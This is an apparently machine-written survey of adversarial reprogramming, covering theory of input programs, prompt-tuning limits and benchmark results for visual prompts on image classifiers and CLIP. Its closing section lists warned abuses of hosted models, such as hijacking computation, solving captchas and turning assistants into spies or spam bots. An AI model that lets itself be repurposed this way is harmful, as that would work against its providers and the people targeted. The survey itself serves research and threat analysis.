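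The result may also have a loophole at every finite training time. A unit that fires on no training example receives no gradient and keeps its starting weights. Corollary 3 treats this unit as zero because the other units grow so much larger. But a program can switch off the large units, whatever the size of their weights, so that the output depends only on the units that never changed.

The two-coordinate network again provides an example. Suppose it starts with four units:

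| Starting weight vector | Starting output weight | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | Grows along v₊ |
| (0, 1) | −1 | Grows along v₋ |
| (−2, −1) | √5 | None |
| (−1, −2) | −√5 | None |

These weights are balanced and live. The program (−2, −2) turns the inputs of the impossible task, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), into (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). The two large units output zero on both. The two unchanged units give a total output of 7√5 − 5√5 = 2√5 on the first input and 5√5 − 7√5 = −2√5 on the second. Both answers are right with the original output mapping, no matter how long training has lasted.

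Proposition 4 does not exclude this, because it describes the limiting network, which outputs exactly zero on both inputs. How often the loophole exists depends on the data. If each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters are at right angles, about a quarter of random units fire on no training example. If the clusters are exact opposites, practically every unit fires on one cluster or the other.

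Experiments on realistic networks offer little support for long training as a defence. The ImageNet classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues successfully reprogrammed were fully trained. Chung and colleagues varied the depth of the source model, not its training time. They found that for two standard designs (VGG and ResNet) the loss on the new task fell along with the loss on the original one, but plain convolutional networks did not follow this pattern. In their experiments with a learned frame, accuracy on CIFAR-10 also stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so those results show little about what makes reprogramming succeed.

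More recent theory has extended the collapse to more classes but still needs special data. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that with more than two classes, each class ends up with its own maximum-margin direction if the starting weights are small and balanced and each unit starts close to one class. Their theorem also assumes orthogonally separable data, and they report that simple real data approximately meets this condition. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) studies a squared loss on training inputs at right angles to each other, and calls this assumption restrictive but useful as a test bed.

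Lyu and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for the leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero. Such a network converges to a linear classifier from small starting weights if the training data is linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every x it also contains −x with the opposite label. A linear classifier has no region of zero output for a program to exploit, so the program could only move the classifier's threshold. They also found that the result is fragile if the data is not symmetric.

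The theorem for many classes suggests that the number of original labels matters. If a network kept one direction per class, ten classes would leave ten directions. Someone who could read all ten exactly would average about 73 per cent on a random Bernoulli task at τ = 0.1, compared with 60 per cent for two directions. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, the number of directions would no longer be a serious limit. This would fit the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose ImageNet networks were much easier to reprogram than those trained on ten Chinese digits. But their networks were deep and convolutional, and nobody seems to have checked whether the units had collapsed to one direction per class.

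## What learning theory says about changing only the input

The two theorems of Englert and Lazić each apply to one kind of network and a narrow class of tasks. Learning theory deals more broadly with which functions a method of adaptation can produce and how many labelled examples it takes to find a good one. An additive program looks weak by the first measure because it turns the frozen model N(x) into N(x + p), so it can only produce shifted copies of the function the model already computes.

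### Which biases a program can set

In a two-layer network with random weights, a program p with d coordinates can set all k biases freely when k is at most d. If k is larger, p can reach at most a d-dimensional slice of the k-dimensional space of biases. For example, in a network with one input coordinate and two units with weights 1 and −1, the program gives the units biases p and −p, so silencing one unit for a given input activates the other. Editing the biases directly could silence both.

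Williams and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and frozen random weights can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region when every bias can be adjusted. Each weight is drawn uniformly from a fixed interval. The result holds with high probability if the layer is wide enough and the activation function is zero below some threshold, as the ReLU is.

The proof starts from a small ordinary network that approximates the function. In a huge random layer, some units will by chance closely match the small network's units, and the biases switch off the rest.

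This requires an enormous width. A unit with 784 inputs and one output has 785 weights. If each weight must fall in a window covering a tenth of the interval, only one random unit in 10⁷⁸⁵ will match. Williams and colleagues therefore treat their theorem as proof that a sufficient width exists, not as an estimate of that width.

Their experiments needed far fewer units. A network with 32,000 units learned seven image tasks, including MNIST, using the same random weights throughout and a separate set of biases for each task. On most tasks it was about as accurate as a fully trained network of the same size, with only 32,000 trainable numbers instead of about 25 million. With 10,000 units, learned biases reached 93.4 per cent on MNIST. A learned mask, which can only keep or delete each unit, reached 91.9 per cent and kept 4,527 units, close to the half that Englert and Lazić's program leaves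 active.

The scale of the frozen weights also mattered. In recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves, bias learning could not reproduce a standard oscillation when the recurrent weights were too small. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters could reproduce it. This resembles the scaling problem in the early experiments on random image networks.

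Universality does not carry over directly to additive programs, because the theorem may need k to be far larger than d. With 784 inputs and 32,000 units, a program has 784 adjustable numbers, about a fortieth as many as bias learning. By a standard count of the regions into which hyperplanes divide space, the program can produce only about 2⁵³⁰⁰ of the 2³²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units on a given input.

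This problem can be avoided if the frozen model's input is much larger than the new task's. Suppose a digit fills 784 coordinates and a frame around it supplies at least k more. The frame alone can then set all k biases, so the universality theorem applies to the digit. For 32,000 units, a greyscale image of 182 × 182 pixels would be large enough. Neither paper makes this argument. It requires every unit in the first layer to receive the whole image, which is not the case in the convolutional networks used in the ImageNet experiments.

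### How many examples a program needs

In their 2026 paper on learnability, Ye and colleagues analyse frozen models that return only their top label. They count how many different sets of answers a reprogrammer could produce on the same examples. The more there are, the more easily one can fit the training examples by luck.

Suppose there are three examples, and the available programs can make the model label them either (tench, tench, goldfish) or (tench, goldfish, goldfish). These are the reachable label patterns. If the output mapping can assign 0 or 1 to each fish, it can relabel each pattern in four ways. This gives at most 2 × 4 = 8 possible lists of answers, but only six are distinct because both patterns can produce 000 and 111.

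For m examples, let R(m) be the largest possible number of reachable patterns, and H(m) the largest number of ways to relabel one of them. The number of answer lists is at most R(m) × H(m). Ye and colleagues use this to limit how much worse the learned combination of program and output mapping can be than the best one available. If the reprogrammer picks the combination with the fewest errors on n random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples exceeds the best possible one by at most

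4√6 × √[(ln R(2n) + ln H(2n) + ln(1/δ))/n].

This holds for any frozen classifier, trained or not. Because the logarithms add, more freedom in the program and more freedom in the output mapping each raise the number of examples needed.

For an additive program x + Mθ, let q be the number of learned values in θ. In the simplest case, the frozen model's scores are linear functions of its input plus constants. For each example and each pair of labels, a flat boundary then divides the values of θ that favour one label from those that favour the other. These boundaries cut the space of programs into cells, and all programs in a cell give the same labels. The number of cells grows at most like a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of q. To come within ε of the best possible error rate, it is therefore enough to have a number of examples of order

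(q + d_H)/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for δ. The number d_H, called the Natarajan dimension, measures the freedom of the output mapping. It is 0 for a fixed label table and equals the number of old labels for a completely free one.

In a ReLU network with L hidden layers, units switching on and off add more boundaries, and q becomes q(L + 1). Ye and colleagues have not derived such a formula for convolutional networks or transformers.

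A free label table can add less to H(m) than its size suggests, because only the labels that the model gives to the examples count. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign one of ten digits to each of a thousand ImageNet labels. But if the model only ever gives the examples 20 of those labels, at most 10²⁰ of the assignments lead to different answers on those examples.

The same counting limits what an additive program can express. For a network with one hidden layer of k units and two labels, the number of reachable patterns is at most

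(1 + 2m)^q × (1 + 2mk)^q.

With q = 784 and k = 32,000, this falls below 2^m once m exceeds about 37,100. Any larger set of examples has some labellings that no program can produce. Doubling the width raises the threshold by fewer than 900 examples, so width cannot easily make up for a small program.

The sample bound is far too pessimistic to guide practice. The program in the original MNIST experiment had 265,851 adjustable values. For an ε of 10 percentage points, q/ε² is about 27 million examples, before any constants or allowance for depth. Elsayed and colleagues trained their program on 60,000 digits, and it did almost as well on new digits as on the training digits. The bound covers the worst possible task, so it does not explain why real programs generalise so well.

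Ye and colleagues also prove that the rate cannot be improved in general. They construct a task with d_R + d_H inputs, where each input's correct label is only slightly more common than the wrong one. The input transformation controls the answers to d_R of these inputs, and the output mapping controls the other d_H. Since examples of one input give no information about the others, the learner has to collect evidence on each separately. In the worst case, any learning method needs at least a constant times (d_R + d_H)/ε² examples.

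The upper and lower bounds therefore grow at the same rate on this task, although their constants differ by a factor of about 28,000. The frozen model and its input transformations were designed for the proof, so the lower bound does not apply to every learned frame.

### The error that more examples cannot remove

Even with unlimited examples, the best available combination of program and output mapping may be worse than the best possible classifier. For an input transformation g, let R_all(g) be the lowest error rate that any relabelling could achieve, and R_H(g) the lowest that the permitted output mappings can achieve. If R* is the error rate of the best possible classifier, the remaining shortfall is the smallest value, over all available g, of

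[R_all(g) − R*] + [R_H(g) − R_all(g)].

The first bracket is the lost information, and the second is the penalty for restricting the output mapping. The split is exact because R_all(g) cancels. Calculating the terms requires knowing the true distribution of the new task, so the split can explain a failure but not predict one. Both brackets also depend on the same g, so the input transformation that preserves the most information may not be the best one for a restricted output mapping.

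The full results of the experiment with rotated digits show how large each part can be. The table gives error rates in per cent for telling odd digits from even ones, with 3,200 examples.

| Input transformation | Output mapping | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single threshold | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| None | Free | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| Choice of four rotations | Single threshold | 36.1 | 33.5 |
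| Choice of four rotations | Free | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Choice of four rotations, untrained network | Free | 43.6 | 50.8 |

More examples helped the restricted versions only a little. With a free output mapping but no rotation, going from 50 to 3,200 examples lowered the fully connected network's error only from 44.2 to 39.8 per cent.

Ye and colleagues conclude from the last row that reprogramming helps only when the frozen model already separates the classes. This is compatible with the theorem that random networks can be reprogrammed, because the two results allow very different input changes. Four rotations and 1,024 label assignments give 4,096 combinations, so choosing one provides only 12 bits of information. That is far too little to describe a digit classifier, so the frozen model has to supply the rest. The theorem's program has a real number for every input coordinate, which is enough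 to turn off every unhelpful unit.

The conclusion is therefore sound for the rotations in the experiment but not for reprogramming in general. The control was also small, with only one random network of each design.

### Bounds based on the source model

Other theories start from the frozen model and its original task. Yang, Tsai and Chen proved an early bound of this kind in 2021, in a paper on reprogramming speech models to classify time series. As Chung and colleagues describe it, the error on the new task is at most the error on the original task plus the Wasserstein distance between the two data distributions. That distance is how far the data points of one distribution must move, on average, to turn it into the other.

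The bound implies that reprogramming succeeds when the model is good at its original task and the new data closely matches the original data, but it does not imply that reprogramming fails otherwise. For example, reprogramming worked on digits with shuffled pixels, which look nothing like photographs. The analysis by Ye and colleagues suggests that this is possible because success depends on whether the model's labels keep the new classes apart, which does not require the inputs to resemble the original data.

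Chung and colleagues consider the earlier bound too rough. They replace the distance with the neural tangent kernel, whose smallest eigenvalue limits the training error. Under their assumptions, this eigenvalue is proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue for the original task, so a better source model should be easier to reprogram.

This kernel is the sum of two parts, one for the input transformation and one for the output mapping. A large eigenvalue can therefore come from the trainable output mapping, so it does not show that changing the input helped. The analysis also gives little information about how many examples are needed. Chung and colleagues argue that small changes in the kernel hardly affect the gap between training and test error, and they focus on the training error.

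They also state a lower bound on the training error, which uses the largest eigenvalue λ_max instead of the smallest. This bound seems to contain a mistake, because their formula for the error supports it only if the fraction σ/(σ + λ_max) is squared.

### What a prompt can change in an attention layer

Transformers allow another kind of input change. A hard prompt is ordinary text, a soft prompt places learned vectors before the input, and prefix tuning puts learned vectors into every attention layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks the three in that order, from least to most expressive.

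For each position in the input, an attention layer gives every content token i a score sᵢ and a value vᵢ, which is a vector. Its output o is the average of the values, weighted in proportion to exp(sᵢ). If a prefix adds one more vector with score s₀ and value v₀, the output becomes

(1 − λ)o + λv₀, where λ = exp(s₀)/(exp(s₀) + Σ exp(sᵢ)).

*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes prefix tuning in this form, as a weighted sum of the original attention and attention to the prefix. Suppose a layer gives two content tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.4 and 0.1. The first token still gets four times as much weight as the second, and no prefix can reverse their order in that layer.

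In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove that prompts and prefixes cannot change the relative attention over the content and can only bias the output of an attention layer. They conclude that these methods are strictly less expressive than retraining all the weights and cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much this matters in practice. In its experiments, prefix tuning changed the attention patterns of language models significantly but still performed badly, which suggests the poor performance has another cause. The two findings are compatible because the relative attention weights stay the same only if the content vectors entering the layer do, and in a deep transformer, a prefix in one layer changes the vectors that enter the next.

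*PrefixMemory-Tuning* instead points to a trade-off in λ. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes much of the attention away from the content, while a short one has little influence on a long input. For example, if all attention scores were equal, ten prefix vectors alongside 990 content tokens would receive only 1 per cent of the attention.

The same formula explains a limit that a longer prompt cannot overcome. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves, under some assumptions about the weights, that a fixed single-layer transformer cannot learn certain data sets of two examples that share a token. At the shared token, the prompt contributes the same vector v to both examples, so it moves both outputs towards the same point. Suppose the attention outputs for the two examples are 0 and 1 without a prompt, and the task requires −1 and 2. No prompt can produce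 both, because the first output reaches −1 only if v is at most −1, and the second reaches 2 only if v is at least 2.

### When prompts can approximate any function

Other theorems show that prompts can make a fixed transformer approximate any function in a broad class. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof for continuous functions from sequences to sequences. The transformer needs only one attention head per layer, but its depth must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

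*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives another construction, in which the prompt in effect describes a neural network and the transformer carries out that network's calculations. One version has eight layers, at most eight attention heads and, in its first layer, a specially designed activation function that reduces the number of prompt tokens the proof requires.

These theorems are consistent with the limits on prompts because they let the researcher choose the frozen weights. They prove that some transformer can follow a sufficiently detailed prompt, much as engineers can design a computer to run any program. Hsu and Lai point out that training is not guaranteed to produce such weights.

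Hsu and Lai's own theorem avoids this problem by using random weights. The limit on relative attention still applies to their single attention layer, but it has no effect because the content is only one token, so there is no attention pattern among content tokens to change.

The theorem requires a long prompt to guarantee a small error. It covers functions on a smooth surface of dimension D inside the input space. If the function's slope is bounded, the error bound shrinks like n^(−2/(2 + D)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompt vectors. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 100 times as many vectors when D = 2, and a million times as many when D = 10.

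Random transformers are also much less responsive to prompts than trained ones in practice. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix tuning on a GPT-2 language model with random weights did barely better than always choosing the most common answer. With trained weights, it did at least as well as the separate classifiers it was compared with. The experiment differs from the theorem in that GPT-2 has many layers and gradient descent had to find a prefix of limited size, whereas Hsu and Lai calculate a long prompt directly from linear equations.

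Training can also restrict what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) examines a model trained to predict tosses of coins whose bias was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. On a new task with only two kinds of coin, soft prompts improved the model's predictions but could not make them optimal.

Suppose half of the coins land heads 20 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent. An ideal predictor starts by giving both values equal probability and soon settles on one of them. The original model has learned to estimate the bias by counting heads and tails, so an ordinary prompt of past tosses can only shift its estimate or make it more confident. No such prompt can make the model assign high probability to both 20 and 80 per cent while ruling out 50 per cent. Soft prompts are more flexible than sequences of tosses, but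 they did not overcome this limit in the experiments. Retraining the weights can change how the model updates its estimate.

### Limits of ordinary text

Hard prompts have an additional limit because there are only finitely many of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, but a set of 2,000 yes-or-no questions has about 10⁶⁰² possible answer lists. If a model's answers depend only on the prompt and the question, 100-token prompts can't produce most of these lists, whatever the model's weights are. In theory, this limit doesn't apply to soft prompts because their entries are real numbers.

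*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. It also proves that deciding whether a good enough prompt of this kind exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. This proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so it does not rule out finding good prompts for ordinary models.

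Yu and colleagues find problems with both very short and very long prompts. If a model cannot solve a task with long answers unaided, a prompt much shorter than the answers will probably not help. With a much longer prompt, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Prefix tuning has a similar trade-off, since a long prefix can crowd out the content. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answers avoid both problems and can improve some transformers on some tasks.

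They also show that, apart from minor factors, the number of examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new questions grows in proportion to the prompt's length. This matches the result of Ye and colleagues for additive programs, where the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of adjustable values.

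## Studies that use reprogramming to adapt pretrained models

Adversarial reprogramming began as an attack, but by 2020 some researchers were presenting it as a way to reuse large models with limited resources. That year Tsai, Chen and Ho reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers for medical tasks such as detecting melanoma. They argued that the method suits fields with too few labelled examples to fine-tune a model (continue training its own weights). Researchers now often call the program a "visual prompt" when the frozen model takes images.

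The usual argument for reprogramming is that it has few values to learn. Ye and colleagues point out in their survey that the size of a program depends mainly on the inputs and outputs of the new task, whereas the number of values learned in fine-tuning grows with the model. They counted the learned values for ViT-B/32, an image transformer, on a satellite-image task, and reprogramming needed fewer than most forms of fine-tuning. The smallest form, retraining only the last layer, needs fewer than reprogramming. It takes 7,690 values for ten classes, while a frame 16 pixels wide around a 224 × 224 image has 39,936. Fitting a program is also slow for its size, because every step of gradient descent has to pass through the whole frozen model.

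### Text and DNA as images

The method soon spread to other kinds of data. Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed text classifiers in 2018, Vinod, Chen and Das used language models for molecules in 2020, and Yang, Tsai and Chen used speech models for time series in 2021. In these studies, the frozen model usually received data not too different from its own. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, went further and made ImageNet classifiers sort text and DNA sequences, which first have to become images:

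1. Every token in the vocabulary (a word, for example) gets its own small square of adjustable pixels.
2. To convert a sentence, the reprogrammer looks up the square for each token and lays the squares side by side in reading order.
3. A padding token fills any space left over, and the reprogrammer cuts off tokens that do not fit.
4. The frozen model classifies the resulting image, and the output mapping turns its label into a label of the new task.
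5. During fitting, gradient descent adjusts the pixels of the squares and leaves the model alone.

A 224 × 224 image holds 196 tokens if each token is a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Each square has 768 values, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words requires learning about 7.7 million values, while the four letters of DNA require only 3,072. This input transformation is more flexible than a single program p because it has a separate learned pattern for each token.

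Neekhara and colleagues assigned several ImageNet labels to each new class and used the highest of their scores as the class's score, whereas earlier work had used the average. If class A's labels score 5 and 1 and class B's score 4 and 4, A has the higher maximum but B has the higher average. They found that using the maximum made fitting faster. It also lets the user read the answer from the model's top label alone, whereas an average requires all the scores.

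"Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming" tested four ImageNet classifiers on six tasks covering sentiment, topics and DNA. The image transformer did best on five of the six, and reprogrammed models beat classifiers based on word frequencies on several tasks. The DNA tasks are the stronger test of the frozen model because the order of the letters matters and frequency counts do poorly. In a sentiment task, the square of the input image that represents a word can itself encode whether the word is positive or negative, so the model only has to add up the evidence.

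Both studies by Neekhara's group include networks with random weights as a control. In the 2018 study, trained networks outperformed random ones by 3 to 67 points, depending on the architecture and the pair of tasks. Such controls are rare in later work on adaptation, which usually compares one pretrained model with another.

### Choosing the output mapping

The first studies fixed the output mapping before fitting the program. Later ones derive it from the training examples, in several ways:

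- A random mapping gives each new class an arbitrary old label.
- A frequency mapping gives each new class an old label that the frozen model often outputs for images of that class.
- An iterative mapping repeats this count as the program changes the model's outputs.
- A Bayesian mapping gives every old label a weight for every new class. If the model outputs "tench" for 40 training images, of which 30 show roses and 10 show tulips, "tench" starts with a weight of about 0.75 for roses and 0.25 for tulips. The method then rescales the weights within each class.
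- A learned linear layer sets all the weights by gradient descent, together with the program.

The Bayesian mapping comes from *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024), which also compares it with the other four. The frozen models were ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, and the much larger ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 12 data sets, including flowers, cars, food, road signs and satellite images. The last row shows YORO, Li and colleagues' method, which calculates a linear rule from all the model's scores. All rows use a frame around the images, which are kept at their original size.

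| Output mapping | Program | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Trained | 27.2 | – |
| Frequency | Trained | 37.2 | 47.6 |
| Iterative | Trained | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Bayesian, top label only | Trained | 45.3 | 53.2 |
| Bayesian, several top labels | Trained | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| Learned linear layer | Trained | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| YORO's linear rule | Untrained | 54.7 | 67.4 |

For ResNet-18, replacing a random mapping with a learned layer doubles the accuracy, even with the same method of changing the input. The effect depends heavily on the number of classes. On house numbers, which have ten classes, a random mapping reached 73.5 per cent and a learned layer 82.1. On 102 kinds of flower, the figures were 11.0 and 76.7. For breeds of cats and dogs, switching from a random to a frequency mapping raised accuracy from 9.3 to 62.9 per cent. ImageNet already has labels for many breeds,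 so a well-chosen mapping can use them, while a random one requires the program to make the network classify a beagle as something unrelated.

YORO's rule is a standard statistical method called linear discriminant analysis. It uses the average score vector μ_c for each new class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary and move together within classes. For a new image with score vector z, the score of class c is

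z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + ln π_c,

where π_c is the share of training images in that class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where images of the same class already vary a lot. With few examples, Σ is unreliable, so the method blends it with a simpler matrix that treats all directions alike. In tests with 16 images per class, this blending raised accuracy from 69.2 to 74.4 per cent for one of the models.

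### What the program adds to a good output mapping

YORO's headline accuracies, 68.6 per cent for ResNet-18 and 78.2 per cent for ResNeXt-101, are higher than those in the table because Li and colleagues first resized every image to 192 × 192 pixels. For ResNet-18, the linear rule scored 8.0 points higher than the best Bayesian mapping with images of the same size, and resizing, an input change that doesn't have to be learned, added another 13.9 points. Li and colleagues nevertheless attribute the method's advantage mainly to its better use of the model's output.

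After resizing, training the program for 20 passes added only 0.7 points for ResNet-18 and 1.2 for ResNeXt-101. When the program covered the whole image instead of a frame, training added 2.8 points for ResNet-18, all of it from three of the 12 data sets. Accuracy rose most on house numbers, as described earlier. It rose from 75.9 to 84.5 per cent on road signs and from 37.8 to 38.6 per cent on cars. Average accuracy on the other nine data sets did not change.

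Longer training still helps with unusual images. On road signs, the older method with a learned linear layer and 200 passes reached 89.5 per cent, five points more than YORO with its short training. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the older method reached only 39.9 per cent, while YORO's rule reached 64.8 per cent with an untrained program. Both methods use a linear function of the same thousand scores, so training the older one missed a good solution that was available. Weak baselines like this can make a new method look better than it is.

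### Visual prompts for CLIP

Recent studies mostly reprogram CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the reprogrammer writes one or more descriptions of each new class, and the output mapping combines their scores into a score for the class. The standard benchmark has 11 data sets and provides 16 labelled images per class.

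Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, argue that a single frame cannot suit every kind of description. In one of their examples, a frame made a picture of an artichoke match the description of its petal colour better but the description of its stem and leaves worse. Their method, DVP, divides the descriptions into groups and fits a separate frame to each. One version groups them by features that a language model identifies as important, such as petal shape or colour, and another groups descriptions with similar wording. DVP then weights each description by how often it is among the best matches for training images of its class.

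Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, return to a single frame and improve the output mapping instead. The problem they address is that descriptions such as "sleek" or "twin-engine" fit many aircraft, so similar models all get high scores. Their method, RVP, first computes a row of class scores f from each class's own descriptions, and then corrects it:

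final scores = f + fE.

The matrix E has one learned number for every pair of classes. A high score for one aircraft can therefore lower the score of another that people easily confuse with it. E starts at zero, so RVP begins with CLIP's original predictions and learns only corrections to them.

The table compares these methods with two earlier ones and with YORO, which also works on CLIP. AR uses a frame and one description per class, and AttrVR uses a frame and several descriptions. The number of learned values is for a data set with 100 aircraft types. The other columns give average percentage accuracy on the benchmark for four versions of CLIP, two built on ResNets and two on transformers.

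| Method | Learned values | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 39,936 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| AttrVR | 39,936 | 64.6 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 78.5 |
| DVP, grouped by wording | 121,808 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 71.0 | 79.7 |
| RVP | 51,936 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 82.7 |
| YORO, untrained program | 200,100 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

YORO calculates its values directly instead of training them, but it does better than RVP on three of the four models. The two studies have the same first author and use the same benchmark, but neither compares its method with the other's.

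Training the program still matters for RVP. The next table shows results on ViT-B/16 without a trained program, without the corrections between classes, or without both. The figure of 67.7 comes from Cai and colleagues, who weighted the descriptions slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.

| | No corrections between classes | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| No trained program | 67.7 | 78.0 |
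| Trained program | 77.9 | 82.7 |

Each change alone adds about 10 points. Together they reach 82.7 per cent, less than the 88 per cent or so expected if their effects were independent. The gains from the program and the output mapping therefore partly overlap, and a study with a weak output mapping will overstate what the program contributes.

The program's benefit also comes largely from one data set, EuroSAT, which consists of satellite pictures only 64 pixels wide, with ten types of land cover. Without a trained program, RVP's accuracy on EuroSAT falls from 92.7 to 58.5 per cent. That drop accounts for about two thirds of the program's total benefit across the benchmark. On the other ten data sets, the program adds 1.7 points on average, though accuracy on flowers and scenes is slightly higher without it.

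The corrections between classes show the opposite pattern, raising accuracy on cars from 68.0 to 84.8 per cent but lowering it slightly on EuroSAT. Li and colleagues found that the corrections tend to help more when the descriptions of different classes overlap more. A program seems most useful when the images are unlike those the frozen model was trained on, and a better output mapping seems most useful when the classes are hard to tell apart.

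The CLIP experiments use only pretrained models, with no random-weight control. The control matters less here because CLIP reached 67.7 per cent accuracy without a program. A network with random weights cannot match images to descriptions, so its accuracy without a program would be close to chance.

### Comparison with linear readouts

A linear readout is a linear classifier trained on the features that a frozen model computes. For CLIP, Li and colleagues show that reprogramming with a linear output mapping amounts to the same thing once the program is fixed. CLIP turns an image into a vector v and each description into a vector t, and its score is t·v/τ, where τ is a constant. If the rows of the matrix T are the description vectors, and ω holds the weights that turn description scores into class scores, the class scores are

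ωᵀTv/τ = Wᵀv, with W = Tᵀω/τ.

The methods all use a linear classifier with weights W and, apart from the program, differ only in how they set W. DVP builds each class's weights from that class's own descriptions, RVP also allows corrections between classes, and an ordinary linear readout can use any weights.

That freedom can reduce accuracy when there are few examples. When Li and colleagues trained an unrestricted linear classifier together with a frame, accuracy on ViT-B/16 was 76.3 per cent, compared with 82.7 for RVP. A mapping with a free weight for every combination of description and class reached 71.5. The next table includes two stronger linear readouts, LP++ and TaskRes, which use CLIP's text vectors to guide the classifier. It also includes CoOp, which learns a few vectors to place before the class name in CLIP's text input. The last column gives the number of learned values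 for 196 types of car.

| Method | What it learns | Average, 11 data sets | Average without EuroSAT | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVP | Frame and output mapping | 82.7 | 81.7 | 82,000 |
| TaskRes | Correction to a linear classifier | 81.7 | 81.6 | 100,000 |
| LP++ | Linear classifier | 81.2 | 80.8 | 101,000 |
| CoOp | Vectors in the text input | 81.1 | 80.7 | 8,000 |

RVP has the highest average, but nearly all of its lead over TaskRes comes from EuroSAT. RVP trails both linear readouts on textures, food and scenes. It also reduces size only slightly, and just over half of its learned values for cars belong to the output mapping. CoOp, which changes only the text input, comes within two points of RVP with a tenth of the learned values, so an image frame is not the most parameter-efficient way to adapt CLIP through its input.

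### Comparison with training the weights

The main comparisons in these studies leave out full fine-tuning, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by keeping the weights fixed. The closest evidence comes from Neekhara and colleagues' 2018 study of text classifiers, which also trained ordinary networks from scratch on the new tasks. The table gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, across three architectures. For each reprogrammed network, it uses the original task that gave the highest accuracy.

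| New task | Reprogrammed | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of surnames (five classes) | 97.0–99.7 | 99.8–99.9 |
| Types of question (six classes) | 95.2–97.6 | 96.7–98.3 |
| Sentiment of Arabic tweets (two classes) | 86.8–88.3 | 87.3–88.8 |

For each architecture, reprogramming came within three points of the accuracy of full training, and on the tweets the reprogrammed LSTM was one point better. However, the tasks were small, and even the smallest replacement table had about 400,000 entries. The results show that a frozen text classifier can be almost as accurate as a newly trained one, but they don't show that adapting it takes fewer learned values.

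### Few examples and limited access

How well reprogramming works with few examples, a setting for which it is often recommended, depends on the method. On the aircraft data, Cai and colleagues found that DVP did worse than AttrVR with one or four images per class and better with eight or more. With one image per class, the DVP version based on important features reached 28.1 per cent and AttrVR 31.5. They attribute this to DVP's weights, which depend on counts that are unreliable with so few images. RVP did best at every size from one to 32 images per class, with a small lead at one image that grew with more. At 32 images it reached 50.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for AttrVR.

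A program is also not the quickest way to adapt a frozen model. On 102 kinds of flower with CLIP's ViT-B/32, YORO took 17 seconds and reached 94.0 per cent accuracy. On the same hardware, DVP took 62 minutes and reached 80.9 per cent, and AttrVR took 45 minutes and reached 76.2 per cent. These times vary greatly with the set-up. Cai and colleagues report less than ten minutes for AttrVR on the same flowers with a larger version of CLIP, but that is still more than 30 times as long as YORO took.

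Input-only methods have the clearest advantage over fine-tuning when the user cannot change the weights, for example because a company runs the model on its own servers. Even then, the user may not need a program. If the service returns all its scores, YORO's linear rule needs only one query for each labelled image, plus queries for a few more images to choose its settings. Fitting a program without gradients takes many more queries. If the service returns only its top label, the user cannot use the linear rule and has to rely on a table of labels and the program's ability to separate the classes.

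## Evidence on the abuse of hosted models

Elsayed and colleagues saw adversarial reprogramming as a threat to companies that let outsiders send inputs to their models. They warned of four kinds of abuse: stealing computation, solving captchas (puzzles that keep automated programs off a website) to open spam accounts, turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots, and using a model for work that its provider considers unethical. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have documented a real attack of this kind using an adversarial program. The evidence comes from researchers' experiments, which mostly test whether such attacks are possible and reveal less about whether an attacker would gain from them.

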